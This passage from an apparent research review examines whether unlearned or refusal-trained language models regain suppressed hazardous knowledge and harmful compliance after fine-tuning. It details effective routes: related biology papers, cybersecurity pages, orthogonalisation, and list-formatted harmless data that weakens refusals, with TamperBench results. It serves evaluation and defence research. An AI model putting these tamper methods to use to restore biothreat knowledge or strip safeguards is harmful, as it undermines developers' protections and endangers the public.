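| *Beyond Forgetting* | Added random vector | Cybersecurity pages from the forget set | 5 texts | LoRA, 15 steps, 0.0002 | 27% to 58% |
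| Dang and colleagues | RMU, NPO and others | WikiText | Three passes over the data | LoRA, 0.0002 | Well below the original |

The passage and step counts follow from the batch sizes and the number of passes over the data.

Singh and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section, doesn't fit in the table because it used questions about historical events. In that experiment, recovery also depended on the unlearning method. Fine-tuning on unrelated questions brought back about half the facts after gradient difference but almost none after RMU. Doubling the number of unlearning steps made little difference, with recall after the same fine-tuning at 48% for gradient difference and 14% for RMU. The unrelated data was in question-and-answer form, like the forget set, so it was unrelated only in subject.

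### Text that sets off the suppression

The five texts in the table's cybersecurity row were web pages about computer security, which don't teach biology. Yet they raised the biology score from 26.8% to 58.1%, almost as much as five biology papers from the forget set, which raised it to 59.0%. *Beyond Forgetting* had suppressed biology and cybersecurity in a single training run, so the web pages were closely related to the suppression even though they were unrelated to the biology questions.

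A likely reason is that fine-tuning corrects only the errors that its data exposes. Łucki and colleagues describe RMU as highly sensitive to keywords. Once a forbidden concept appears, the model's activations are disturbed for the rest of the text. The model then predicts the following words badly, so the loss is high and there is a strong gradient against whatever causes the disturbance. An article about a football club doesn't set off the suppression, so the model already predicts it well and training has almost nothing to correct.

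On this account, an evaluator should check whether the recovery data triggers the suppression, which need not depend on whether the data and the test share a subject. This would explain why training on ten biology papers can restore more of the capability than training on a thousand Wikipedia articles.

It might also explain how WikiText sometimes succeeds. Wikipedia covers viruses and hacking too, so a large enough sample includes some text related to WMDP. Suppose one passage in 200 sets off the suppression. A sample of ten passages would then have only about a 5% chance of including one, whereas 1,600 passages would include about eight. Łucki and colleagues needed only five to ten texts close to the forgotten material.

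This can't be the whole explanation. At the same rate, the 1,000 texts in *Beyond Forgetting* would have included about five such passages, and the model was trained on each of them three times without recovering. The cybersecurity result holds only for the variant with a random vector. When the added vector represented truthfulness, sentiment or refusal, five cybersecurity pages left the biology score between 28% and 34%. Five biology papers led to only slightly better scores for two of these three models, so the vector used for suppression also affects how much data is needed.

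### What the unlearning left for other text to repair

Unrelated text could also undo suppression by repairing general damage from unlearning. This works only if the suppression and the damage involve the same weight changes. McKinney and colleagues' results fit this idea. On 30,000 ordinary instructions, they measured how far each unlearned model's word probabilities had moved from the original's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. It was 0.067 for ELM, 0.053 for RMU and 0.029 for K-FADE. K-FADE, which had the smallest divergence, was also the method that training on WikiText reversed least.

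The mathematics of K-FADE suggests why. If unlearning shifts the weights by δ, the resulting change in the model's output on retained text is approximately

KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

where G is a matrix that records how sensitive this output is to each combination of weight changes. K-FADE moves the weights in the direction G⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the forgetting objective. Multiplying by G⁻¹ makes the step large in directions that hardly affect the retained text and small in directions that affect it a lot. For the biology questions, the retained text was WikiText.

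Suppose someone fine-tunes the model on WikiText, and the original weights were already close to the best ones for that text. The gradient pulling the weights back is then about Gδ. K-FADE is designed to keep δ's effect on WikiText small, so this gradient is weak.

In a simplified example with two directions, WikiText has a sensitivity of 1 to the first and 0.01 to the second. Each training step, with a step size of 0.05, multiplies the remaining shift in each direction by 1 − 0.05 × sensitivity. After 100 steps, only 0.6% of the shift in the first direction is left, compared with 95% in the second. Biology papers may be much more sensitive to the second direction, in which case training on them would remove the rest. McKinney and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it predicts the pattern they found, in which K-FADE's suppression withstood fine-tuning on WikiText but not on related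 papers.

WikiText has a weakness as a test of whether unrelated data can restore a suppressed capability. It was the retain set during unlearning in *Beyond Forgetting* and for the RMU model that Łucki and colleagues used, which means the developers explicitly trained those models to process this text as before. It is therefore not very surprising if fine-tuning on WikiText fails to recover anything. Other unrelated text, such as fiction or customer emails, might give a different result.

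However, including data in the retain set during unlearning doesn't always prevent that data from restoring suppressed knowledge later. Łucki and colleagues had used the permitted biology questions as retain data for their NPO and DPO models, but fine-tuning on ten of those questions still restored much of the suppressed knowledge.

General damage to a model doesn't reliably predict recovery either. Singh and colleagues used a language model to compare each unlearned model's answers to ordinary requests with the original model's answers. A score of 0.5 means the answers were equally good. RMU scored 0.37 and KL-Div 0.36, so their answers had declined by almost the same amount. But fine-tuning on the same unrelated questions raised recall by only 2 points for RMU and by 39 points for KL-Div.

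### Differences in method and training

The suppression method clearly matters, since McKinney and colleagues and Singh and colleagues each got different results for different methods with the same recovery data. Dang and colleagues made a closer comparison by unlearning each model twice, once in the usual way and once with small amounts of random noise added to its activations on retained text. The noise was meant to stop a stray forbidden word from derailing an answer to a harmless question. It did make the models more reliable in this way, but they generally recovered more of the suppressed capability from WikiText than the models unlearned without noise. A small change to the unlearning procedure can therefore alter the result of a test with unrelated data.

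But models suppressed with RMU recovered fully after training on WikiText in McKinney and colleagues' study, and stayed well below their original score in Dang and colleagues' study. The training settings may explain the difference, since the first study trained all the weights and the second used LoRA. LoRA can change each weight matrix in only a limited number of directions, 128 in this case. Łucki and colleagues undid RMU with the same settings by training on biology papers, so LoRA doesn't rule out recovery. But it may make recovery harder when the training data moves the weights only weakly toward it.

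The number of steps is a less likely explanation for the wider split. The longest WikiText run in *Beyond Forgetting* was substantial, with 3,000 steps (15 times as many as McKinney and colleagues used) and a learning rate 20 times as high. The two learning rates aren't directly comparable, because LoRA usually needs a higher one, and McKinney and colleagues averaged each step over eight passages, while the WikiText run used one passage per step.

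No one has changed these factors one at a time. A useful experiment would train two copies of one RMU model on the same WikiText passages, one with LoRA and the other by updating all the weights. If only full fine-tuning restored the biology score, the training method would explain the disagreement. If both methods restored it, the two groups more likely got different results because they applied RMU differently.

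### Knowledge that Wikipedia text failed to reveal

For several of the models that WikiText didn't restore, other tests show that the knowledge was still there. Both Dang and colleagues and *Beyond Forgetting* used a method called orthogonalisation, which changes the model's activations while it runs and involves no further training. At each layer, the experimenter averages the difference between the unlearned and original models' activations on forbidden material. This gives a direction r, scaled to length one, and the experimenter removes it from each activation h:

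h′ = h − (h · r) r

In Dang and colleagues' tests, this raised the biology score of the RMU model from 28.0% to 64.0%, compared with 64.5% for the original model. A model suppressed with NPO rose from 28.8% to 62.4%. In *Beyond Forgetting*, all four models with added vectors reached between 62% and 64%.

The directions come partly from the original model, but they can't supply the answers to more than a thousand different questions, because each layer has only one direction and it is the same for every question. Łucki and colleagues also computed directions without the original model, using the unlearned model's own activations on WikiText for comparison. This recovered less but still raised their RMU model's score from 29.9% to 52.5%.

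An evaluator who had tried only WikiText would therefore have badly underestimated these models' biology knowledge. The models had kept nearly all of it, but training on a thousand Wikipedia articles didn't bring it out.

Researchers can also hide a capability in a model deliberately, so that they know from the start it is there. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) trained models to perform a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Good performance with the password shows that the capability is present, so if fine-tuning without the password fails to recover it, the failure is due to the fine-tuning.

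When skills were locked behind passwords, a few good demonstrations of a task were often enough to restore full performance on it. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, including some with different passwords. This resembles the recovery of biology knowledge with cybersecurity pages, where the same kind of training had suppressed both subjects. The demonstrations still showed competent work on a locked task, so the result doesn't show that ordinary text would have the same effect. Locking a skill behind a password also differs from unlearning, and may be easier to reverse.

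Another approach is to look inside the model for traces of the forgotten material. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a small model to recall one inserted sentence, then applied five unlearning methods to it. After each method, a linear probe could still perfectly distinguish the memorised text from similar text.

This is weaker evidence than orthogonalisation, because a trace of memorisation doesn't show that the model can still recover the sentence. In another model, Rupa and Andy removed the direction that their probe relied on, and the model still recited its memorised texts almost as well as before. Recitation depended little on the trace there, so a trace may also remain in a model that can no longer recite.

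### Reading the result of a test

If a capability returns after training on unrelated data, that is strong evidence that unlearning had hidden it, even if the training also repaired general damage. Repairing a model can't supply facts its weights no longer contain. But the evaluator has to check that the data doesn't contain the tested facts, which is easier for ten short texts than for a large sample of Wikipedia.

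If fine-tuning on unrelated data doesn't restore a capability, related data still might. K-FADE resisted fine-tuning on WikiText but not on biology papers, and the models in *Beyond Forgetting* resisted a thousand Wikipedia articles but not a small number of relevant papers.

A test with unrelated data can support a narrower claim, that ordinary fine-tuning does not undo the unlearning by accident. This may matter to a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. The company can check it directly by testing on data like its customers' own, though a customer in biological research may have data much like the permitted papers that restored these models.

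McKinney and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for such companies, which is to save the weight change made by unlearning and add it again after fine-tuning:

θ_final = θ_fine-tuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_original)

This lowered the biology score again, even for models fine-tuned on part of the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE than with RMU or ELM. The company can do this only while it controls the weights, because anyone who has downloaded the model can skip the last step.

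## Does fine-tuning recover knowledge or teach it?

Fine-tuning can both recover knowledge and teach it. If the recovery data leaves out the tested facts and a control model doesn't improve after training on it, nearly all of a suppressed model's improvement is recovery. A model that never had the knowledge would also improve if the data included the papers behind the test questions, or if the test were multiple choice.

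Recovery data can contain the tested answers even after an evaluator has split the questions into training and test sets. WMDP has many near-duplicates, such as two cybersecurity questions about the purpose of the same program file in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. A random split could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Deeb and Roger therefore removed near-duplicates from their version of WMDP, and they also removed questions that tested a skill.

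The data can also contain clues to the answers. One TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City, and the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Someone who had never heard of this author could pick the name out of four options. A model trained on questions about other authors could learn that the names of TOFU's authors tend to match their birthplaces.

Finally, the data may only teach the style of the test, such as answering with a single letter or favouring the longest option.

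### Gains without prior knowledge

Feng and colleagues looked for such gains in Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it had no knowledge of TOFU's fictitious authors to recover. They used 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of the 200 authors, and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on held-out questions about other people improved significantly. In an unlearned model, an evaluator might have mistaken the same improvement for recovery.

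Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to spurious correlations in TOFU, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of clues about TOFU's fictional authors from the effect of practice with multiple choice. Phi-1.5 might have improved just as much after fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions about geography. They also don't explain how they kept the fictional authors in the training set separate from those in the test set. With ten questions per author, splitting by question would put some authors in both sets.

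Written answers leave less room for this kind of gain. Yoon and colleagues counted a TOFU author's name as recovered only if the model wrote the full name exactly. A model can easily pick which of four names suits Kuwait City, but it is almost impossible for it to write "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" in full from the same clue.

### Scoring by letter and by text

There are at least two ways to read a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. In letter scoring, the model receives the question and its four options, and the evaluator takes whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability. In text scoring, the model receives only the question, and the evaluator checks how probable each option's text is as the answer:

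Letter answer = argmax over ℓ in {A, B, C, D} of P(ℓ | question and options)

Text answer = argmax over a₁, …, a₄ of (1 ÷ |a|) · log P(a | question)

|a| is the number of tokens in the option. Each extra token lowers an option's total probability, so dividing by |a| keeps long options from losing only because of their length. Suppose a two-token option has token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and a four-token option has 0.5 for every token. The short option has the higher total probability, 0.10 against 0.06, but the long one has the higher average log probability, −0.69 against −1.15, so text scoring selects the long one.

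Feng and colleagues fine-tuned suppressed models and scored their answers to WMDP's biology questions by letter and by text. The models tended to regain the original model's accuracy with letter scoring, but they didn't with text scoring, especially after NPO. The gap was also large in the prompting test described earlier, where the suppressed model scored 53.9% by letter but 26.3% on the text it wrote.

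The letter scores may partly reflect shortcuts, since a model that sees all four options can rule some out without knowing the answer. Fine-tuning may also have restored enough knowledge to choose an answer but not to produce one. NPO lowers the probability of particular answers, and their wording could stay improbable even after the model can again pick the right letter.

Unsuppressed models also do worse with text scoring than with the answer options in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on WMDP's biology questions. The model answered 72.4% correctly with the options in the prompt, but 46.3% on a text-scored subset. An evaluator therefore needs the original model's text score before treating a suppressed model's low text score as a failure to recover.

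The scoring can also change which suppression method looks better. In another test, Feng and colleagues searched for short strings of tokens that would make each model answer biology questions correctly. When the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, the search succeeded slightly less often after RMU or NPO than on the original model. When the model had to write the answer, the search succeeded less often after RMU than on the original model, but more often after NPO.

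They draw two principles from these results. "Minimal information injection" means that a test should add as little information as possible to the model. "Downstream task awareness" means that the test should cover the ways people will use the model, including for free-form writing.

The researchers estimate, in bits, how much information a prompt can add. Each answer to a four-choice question takes 2 bits, so recording the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions takes roughly 1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so it could in principle contain all those answers.

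To support their argument that a string can inject knowledge into a model, Feng and colleagues overfitted a small Llama model on the benchmark and then used it to search for a string. The string raised the accuracy of the original model, before overfitting, from 39.9% to 53.8%. But the search used a model trained on the answers, which makes injection easier than in the usual test. The result also doesn't show that the string in the original study injected knowledge, because the search for that string used fewer than ten questions.

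Counting bits is even less useful for fine-tuning. By the same arithmetic, the ten biology papers that Łucki and colleagues used could hold about 150,000 bits. Finding out how much a text teaches requires taking a model that lacks the knowledge and training it on the text.

### Control models

To test whether fine-tuning recovers knowledge or teaches it, researchers can apply the same fine-tuning to a control model that never had the knowledge. If the control's score improves, the improvement must come from answers in the data, clues or practice.

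A control is easier to obtain for some benchmarks than for others. For TOFU, researchers can fine-tune a fresh model on only the authors it should remember. For knowledge from pretraining, they need a model pretrained without that knowledge, which few groups can afford.

Even with a control, a shorter fine-tuning run can be more informative than the longest one. Chen and colleagues repeatedly trained TOFU models on data that included the forgotten answers. Their recovery score is roughly the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word when given the beginning. The gaps in the table are the suppressed model's score minus the control's.

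| Passes over the data | Control | RMU | RMU gap | NPO | NPO gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.393 | 0.137 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.649 | 0.565 | 0.200 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.695 | 0.255 | 0.158 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.810 | 0.404 | 0.278 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.634 | 0.820 | 0.455 |

The gap between the RMU model and the control was widest after five passes. By the tenth, the RMU model had almost reached the maximum score of 1 while the control was still learning. The NPO model's lead over the control kept growing, but after ten passes the control's score was nearly half the NPO model's.

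Controls matter even more when the recovery data states the fact. Rupa and Andy edited a small model so that it no longer produced a secret it had memorised, then trained it on the secret itself. The secret returned within one to three training steps, wherever in the network they had made the edit. They take this as evidence that the edit hadn't removed the secret. But the unedited model also took two steps by the same measure, so the number of steps can't show whether a model has lost the secret.

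In their other, more informative test, they trained on background text that never contained the secret. The unedited model assigned the secret a probability of almost 1 after the first step. The edited model's probability stayed below 0.003 for all 50 steps, and that of a randomly initialised control stayed below 0.016. By this test, the edited model was no better at recovering the secret than a model that had never learned it.

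A suppressed model can also do worse than the control. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with a control after a short fine-tuning run meant to bring back a forgotten kind of image. On handwritten digits, output of the forgotten kind rose less in every unlearned model than in the control, but on celebrity photographs it rose more in every unlearned model. The digit result doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, because strong suppression can also slow relearning.

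### Knowledge from fine-tuning and from pretraining

Deeb and Roger used random birthdays because knowing one person's birth year doesn't help a model guess anyone else's. After multiple-choice fine-tuning, their control model, which had never learned the birthdays, reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones, compared with 25% for guessing.

Part of that difference is probably luck, because they reported their best result. Multiple-choice fine-tuning taught this model very little, so the gains in Phi-1.5 may have come from clues in TOFU or from Phi-1.5's inexperience with multiple choice.

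The birthdays also allowed Deeb and Roger to test facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, though it was still high after RMU. A rate of 35% sounds like a third of the knowledge, but it may represent almost none. Suppose the original model scored 98%, the level they reached in a related test. A 35% recovery rate would then mean an accuracy of 34.3%, only about 3 points above the control. As a share of the distance between the control and the original model, that is

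(34.3 − 31.2) ÷ (98 − 31.2) ≈ 0.05

For facts from pretraining, by contrast, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. Whether a suppression method appears to work can therefore depend on where the knowledge came from. Benchmarks with invented facts make it easy to build a control, but they may make unlearning look more robust than it is. Benchmarks such as WMDP test knowledge from pretraining but usually lack a control.

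This difference isn't universal. Deeb and Roger tried only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, and other researchers have recovered TOFU's facts almost completely from some suppressed models.

The result was also sensitive to a small flaw in the data. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and fine-tuning recovered the suppressed facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and fine-tuning no longer recovered most of the facts suppressed by gradient difference or training on wrong answers. They don't explain why a few repeated names had such a large effect.

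### Models pretrained without the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues set out to test data filtering as a safeguard, but their models can also serve as controls for WMDP's biology questions. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used unfiltered data for one model and, for the others, removed documents likely to contain biothreat-proxy knowledge, the kind that WMDP tests.

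Their filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strong version removed every document containing at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in the final stage. The weak version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and removed only about 5% of the total. Neither version noticeably harmed the models' performance on unrelated subjects. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000, which helps explain why such controls are rare.

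For comparison, they suppressed the same knowledge in the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which trains small additions to the weights so that forbidden text produces activations at right angles to the original ones, while activations for harmless text stay roughly the same. A second version added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to bring out the unwanted knowledge and trains the model to resist these disturbances.

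Both approaches worked about equally well before any fine-tuning. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more, and filtering lowered scores slightly more under fill-in scoring, a form of text scoring that doesn't show the model the options.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers containing biothreat-proxy knowledge. The training lasted up to 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens, including repeats. They averaged the results of two runs that updated all the weights and two that used LoRA. Separately, they fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text with the same settings.

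| Model | After biothreat-proxy papers | After Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining | Improved, but stayed below the unfiltered model | No improvement |
| Circuit breaking, either version | Returned to the unfiltered model's level after little training | Suppression quickly failed |

The filtered models were the more resistant under both multiple-choice and fill-in scoring.

The Wikipedia result is strong evidence of recovery. Models without the knowledge gained nothing from this text, so it can't have taught the circuit-breaking models what they regained. For the same reason, teaching probably doesn't explain the cases in the previous section where Wikipedia text undid unlearning.

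The filtered models learned something from the biothreat-proxy papers. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, WMDP's questions came from the same set of papers, so the papers probably contained many of the answers. After hundreds of millions of tokens, a high score could reflect both recovered and newly learned knowledge. The circuit-breaking models returned to their old level much earlier in fine-tuning, which suggests recovery.

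Other recovery experiments used far less text. Łucki and colleagues' training on ten papers, for example, used roughly a ten-thousandth of the amount here.

The filtered models seem to score low because they lack facts rather than because they can't handle the subject. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it.

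The filtered models are still an imperfect control for unlearning. The term list included general words such as "bioinformatics", so the filter also removed harmless biology that a suppressed model would still know. That background might help a suppressed model learn faster from new papers, so results from the filtered models might underestimate how much it learns from them. O'Brien and colleagues also used only running text for these runs, so their results don't show whether models would learn more or less from question-answer pairs.

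### Shortcuts in multiple choice

Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues also gave three language models the options without the questions, and each picked the right answer at least half the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their guesses had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180, so the models probably relied on similar cues.

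O'Brien and colleagues removed these 405 shortcut questions to make a more robust multiple-choice test. The table shows their own models' accuracy on both groups of questions.

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Some shortcuts depend on knowledge, since a model that knows some biology can sometimes tell which of four statements is true without seeing the question. Filtering lowered accuracy by 17 to 24 points on the shortcut questions but by only about 9 points on the rest.

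The first column makes small gains on WMDP hard to interpret. The filtered models scored about 40% on the full set of biology questions despite having little of the relevant knowledge, while Zephyr scored only 31.2% after RMU. These models aren't directly comparable, but Zephyr's low score suggests that suppression may also stop a model from using shortcuts. If so, a rise from 31% to 40% after fine-tuning might only mean that the model can use shortcuts again. A rise to 62%, as in Łucki and colleagues' experiment, is much harder to explain this way.

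Some manipulations raised the filtered models' scores without supplying the facts. O'Brien and colleagues shifted the models' internal activations in a direction they had optimised on 32 held-out questions. This worked surprisingly well with multiple choice but not with fill-in scoring, and they suspect it triggered general strategies for answering multiple-choice questions.

They also had another language model rewrite the biothreat-proxy papers with false information, then added the rewritten papers to the final stage of pretraining. They expected this to lower the filtered models' scores, but it often raised them. They suggest that text resembling biology writing helps models exploit shortcuts. That can't fully explain the result, because scores also rose on tests that weren't multiple choice. One version of the rewritten papers left common biological knowledge unchanged, so the models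 may have learned some true background from it.

Practice with the test format raised these models' scores only slightly. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 98,764 multiple-choice items from MMLU's training data, after removing items that their list of biology terms flagged. On the more robust WMDP questions, the unfiltered model's accuracy rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the weakly filtered model's rose from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap between them stayed at almost 10 points, so unfamiliarity with multiple choice can't explain the filtered model's lower score. Both models had already seen billions of tokens of instruction data that included multiple-choice questions, so a model with less of this experience could gain much more.

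### Correcting a comparison between formats

An invented example shows how a control can change the ranking of recovery formats. A suppressed model and a control both start at 25% on a four-choice test, the level of guessing. An evaluator fine-tunes a fresh copy of each model on each kind of data:

| Recovery data | Suppressed model | Control model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that state the tested facts | 55% | 40% | 15 points |
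| Multiple choice about other facts | 49% | 31% | 18 points |
| Questions and answers about other facts | 43% | 27% | 16 points |
| Unrelated articles | 34% | 25% | 9 points |

The articles that state the tested facts rank third at recovering the knowledge, behind both question formats, after the control's score is subtracted. Without that subtraction, they rank first and appear to be the best way to recover it.

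Simple subtraction overcorrects, however, when the data teaches a lot. Some of the facts that the articles taught the control may be facts that the suppressed model would have recovered anyway, and subtraction removes those too. If teaching and recovery affect facts independently, a better estimate starts by correcting for guessing:

k = (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

Share recovered = (k_suppressed − k_control) ÷ (1 − k_control)

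For the articles, k is 0.40 for the suppressed model and 0.20 for the control, so the share recovered is (0.40 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20), or 25%. The same calculation gives 26% for multiple choice, 22% for questions and answers, and 12% for unrelated articles. After this correction, the articles recover almost as much as multiple choice. The assumption of independence may be wrong, so an evaluator should report both models' scores as well as the corrected figure.

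Articles about the forgotten subject need this correction most, especially if the test questions come from them or the training is long. Multiple-choice data also needs it when the test is multiple choice, because practice and shortcuts can raise the score. For question-answer pairs, the need depends on how the test is scored. TOFU's clues may help a model choose between four names but are much less likely to help it write one in full. Unrelated text needs it least, and Wikipedia text taught the filtered models nothing measurable.

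Raw text and multiple choice are especially hard to compare without a control, because fine-tuning on either can raise a score without recovering any knowledge. Qian and colleagues found leads for raw text, but a control could shrink those leads if the raw text taught more facts, or widen them if the multiple-choice data gave more practice.

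## Does format matter for refusal training?

The format of harmless data affects how much the data weakens a model's refusals. Harmful data has removed most refusals in nearly every comparison, but researchers have mostly tested it in one format, prompts with responses.

### What fine-tuning has to change

Because refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, whether the model gives a harmful answer depends on whether it refuses and, if it doesn't, on whether it can produce anything useful:

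P(harmful answer) = P(no refusal) × P(useful answer | no refusal)

Suppose a refusal-trained model tries to answer 2% of harmful requests and succeeds in 90% of those attempts, so it gives a harmful answer 1.8% of the time. Fine-tuning that raises the rate of attempts to 60% brings this to 54%. If unlearning had also cut the success rate to 10%, the same fine-tuning would bring it to only 6%. Fine-tuning a refusal-trained model only has to change its general tendency to decline, and many kinds of data might do that.

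In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on 100 harmful requests paired with answers, then tested them on 330 other harmful requests. The share of replies that GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness grade rose from 0.3% to 80.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 1.8% to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A hundred examples can't have taught the models how to answer all those other requests, so the models must already have known most of what they wrote.

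*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports where the change appears inside a model. The researchers trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models, then applied the same probes to 138 versions of these models they had fine-tuned on harmless data. At the last token of the request, the probes separated the two groups about as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions that had become less likely to refuse, compared with 87% in the others.

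The fine-tuned models therefore still carried the information that a request was harmful, but their internal state just before the first word of the answer had changed. A probe can't show that this change caused the weaker refusals, but the two were closely related, with larger changes in the models whose harmful compliance had risen most. The pattern resembles the TOFU result with stock phrases, where fine-tuning brought back names by restoring the way an answer begins.

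### Harmless data in different formats

Harmless data also weakens refusals, though much less than harmful data. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers, 16.1% of Llama's replies and 31.8% of GPT-3.5's received the highest harmfulness grade.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked which harmless fine-tuning examples weaken refusals most. Many of those they found were lists or maths questions, so they tested the list format directly. After fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave fully harmful answers to 13.0% of harmful requests. The rate was 55.5% when they first rewrote the answers in such examples as lists.

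This is the clearest evidence that format matters for refusals, because the rewriting changed the form of the answers but not their subject. The gap is also too large to be chance variation between training runs, since the standard deviation over five runs was 8.6 points for the original answers and 5.4 for the lists. He and colleagues suggest that the list format may change the first few words of a reply, where a refusal would normally begin. That explanation fits the probe results, but the experiment covers only one small, old model.

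*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports a broader comparison. The researchers fine-tuned seven of their models on each of five harmless datasets, three times per model, using the same number of examples and training steps in every run. The table shows how many of the 21 runs on each dataset raised harmful compliance by at least 10 percentage points.

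| Dataset | Contents | Runs that weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Everyday instructions | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | Everyday instructions | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca | Coding instructions | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

The median rise was 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 points for Code-Alpaca. The three GSM8K runs that weakened refusals all used OLMo-2-13B. An evaluator would have concluded that harmless fine-tuning is safe for all seven models if they had tested only with exam questions, and the opposite if they had tested only with Alpaca.

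Runs that differed only in their random seed typically gave compliance rates 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart. If two formats are compared with one run each, a difference caused by the seed could therefore look like an effect of format.

The five datasets differ in subject as well as format. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) came closer to separating the two in *Do as I do (Safely)* by presenting the same tasks in different formats. Fine-tuning on task data in its usual layout, such as multiple-choice questions, left refusals intact, but fine-tuning on the same data rewritten as instructions could weaken them.

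This may be because the harmful requests in these tests are also instructions. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions trains the model to answer requests of that form, much as fine-tuning on name questions about other authors restored the forgotten names in TOFU. Exam questions look less like the test requests, so training on them may have less effect on how the model responds to those requests.

Matching the format also helps defenders. Eiras and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data to keep the model's behaviour from changing. On one dataset, refusals written in the format of the user's data usually kept harmful answers below 5%, even at 1% of the mixture. Refusals in a standard format were much less effective, and in some cases left harmful answers at 40% or more at every proportion tested, up to half the data.

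### Conflicting results for maths data

Studies disagree about the effect of fine-tuning on the maths dataset GSM8K, even when they use the same model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept refusing after all three GSM8K runs in the comparison above, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K made the same model substantially less safe.

The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat conflict in the same way. After He and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 random GSM8K problems, it gave fully harmful answers to 41% of requests. When Eiras and colleagues fine-tuned it on the full dataset in its usual layout, it gave no harmful answers to requests from the same benchmark. They used far more problems but made fewer passes over them, so the amount and kind of training may matter more here than the format.

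Given these conflicts, the table doesn't establish that maths problems, or any other kind of task data, are generally safe. It is still good evidence that instruction data weakened refusals more than task data did under one training procedure.

### Harmful data in TamperBench

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, is the largest comparison that includes harmful data. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Eight of the nine attacks used fine-tuning, two with harmless data and six with harmful data. The ninth altered the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

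They scored the replies with StrongREJECT, which gives a refusal 0 and scores other answers up to 1 based on how specific and convincing they are. For each fine-tuning attack, they reported the highest score from the search over 40 combinations of settings described earlier. They capped the loss of general knowledge at 10% of the model's original accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so a model that started at 45% could fall to 40.5%.

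| Harmful fine-tuning data | Mean score across the 21 models |
|---|---|
| Prompts and responses, training all weights | 0.82 |
| Prompts and responses, training with LoRA | 0.81 |
| Prompts and responses translated into French | 0.76 |
| Prompts and responses with added wording, version 1 | 0.84 |
| Prompts and responses with added wording, version 2 | 0.79 |
| Prompts and responses with added wording, version 3 | 0.76 |

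The means differ by at most 0.08, and every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. An evaluator who tried only the weakest of the six attacks would therefore have slightly underestimated the average harm but still found that refusals mostly failed. The choice of data mattered much more in some of the unlearning experiments, where biology papers restored knowledge that Wikipedia text didn't.

Larger models were no more resistant. In preliminary tests with a different set of 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93.

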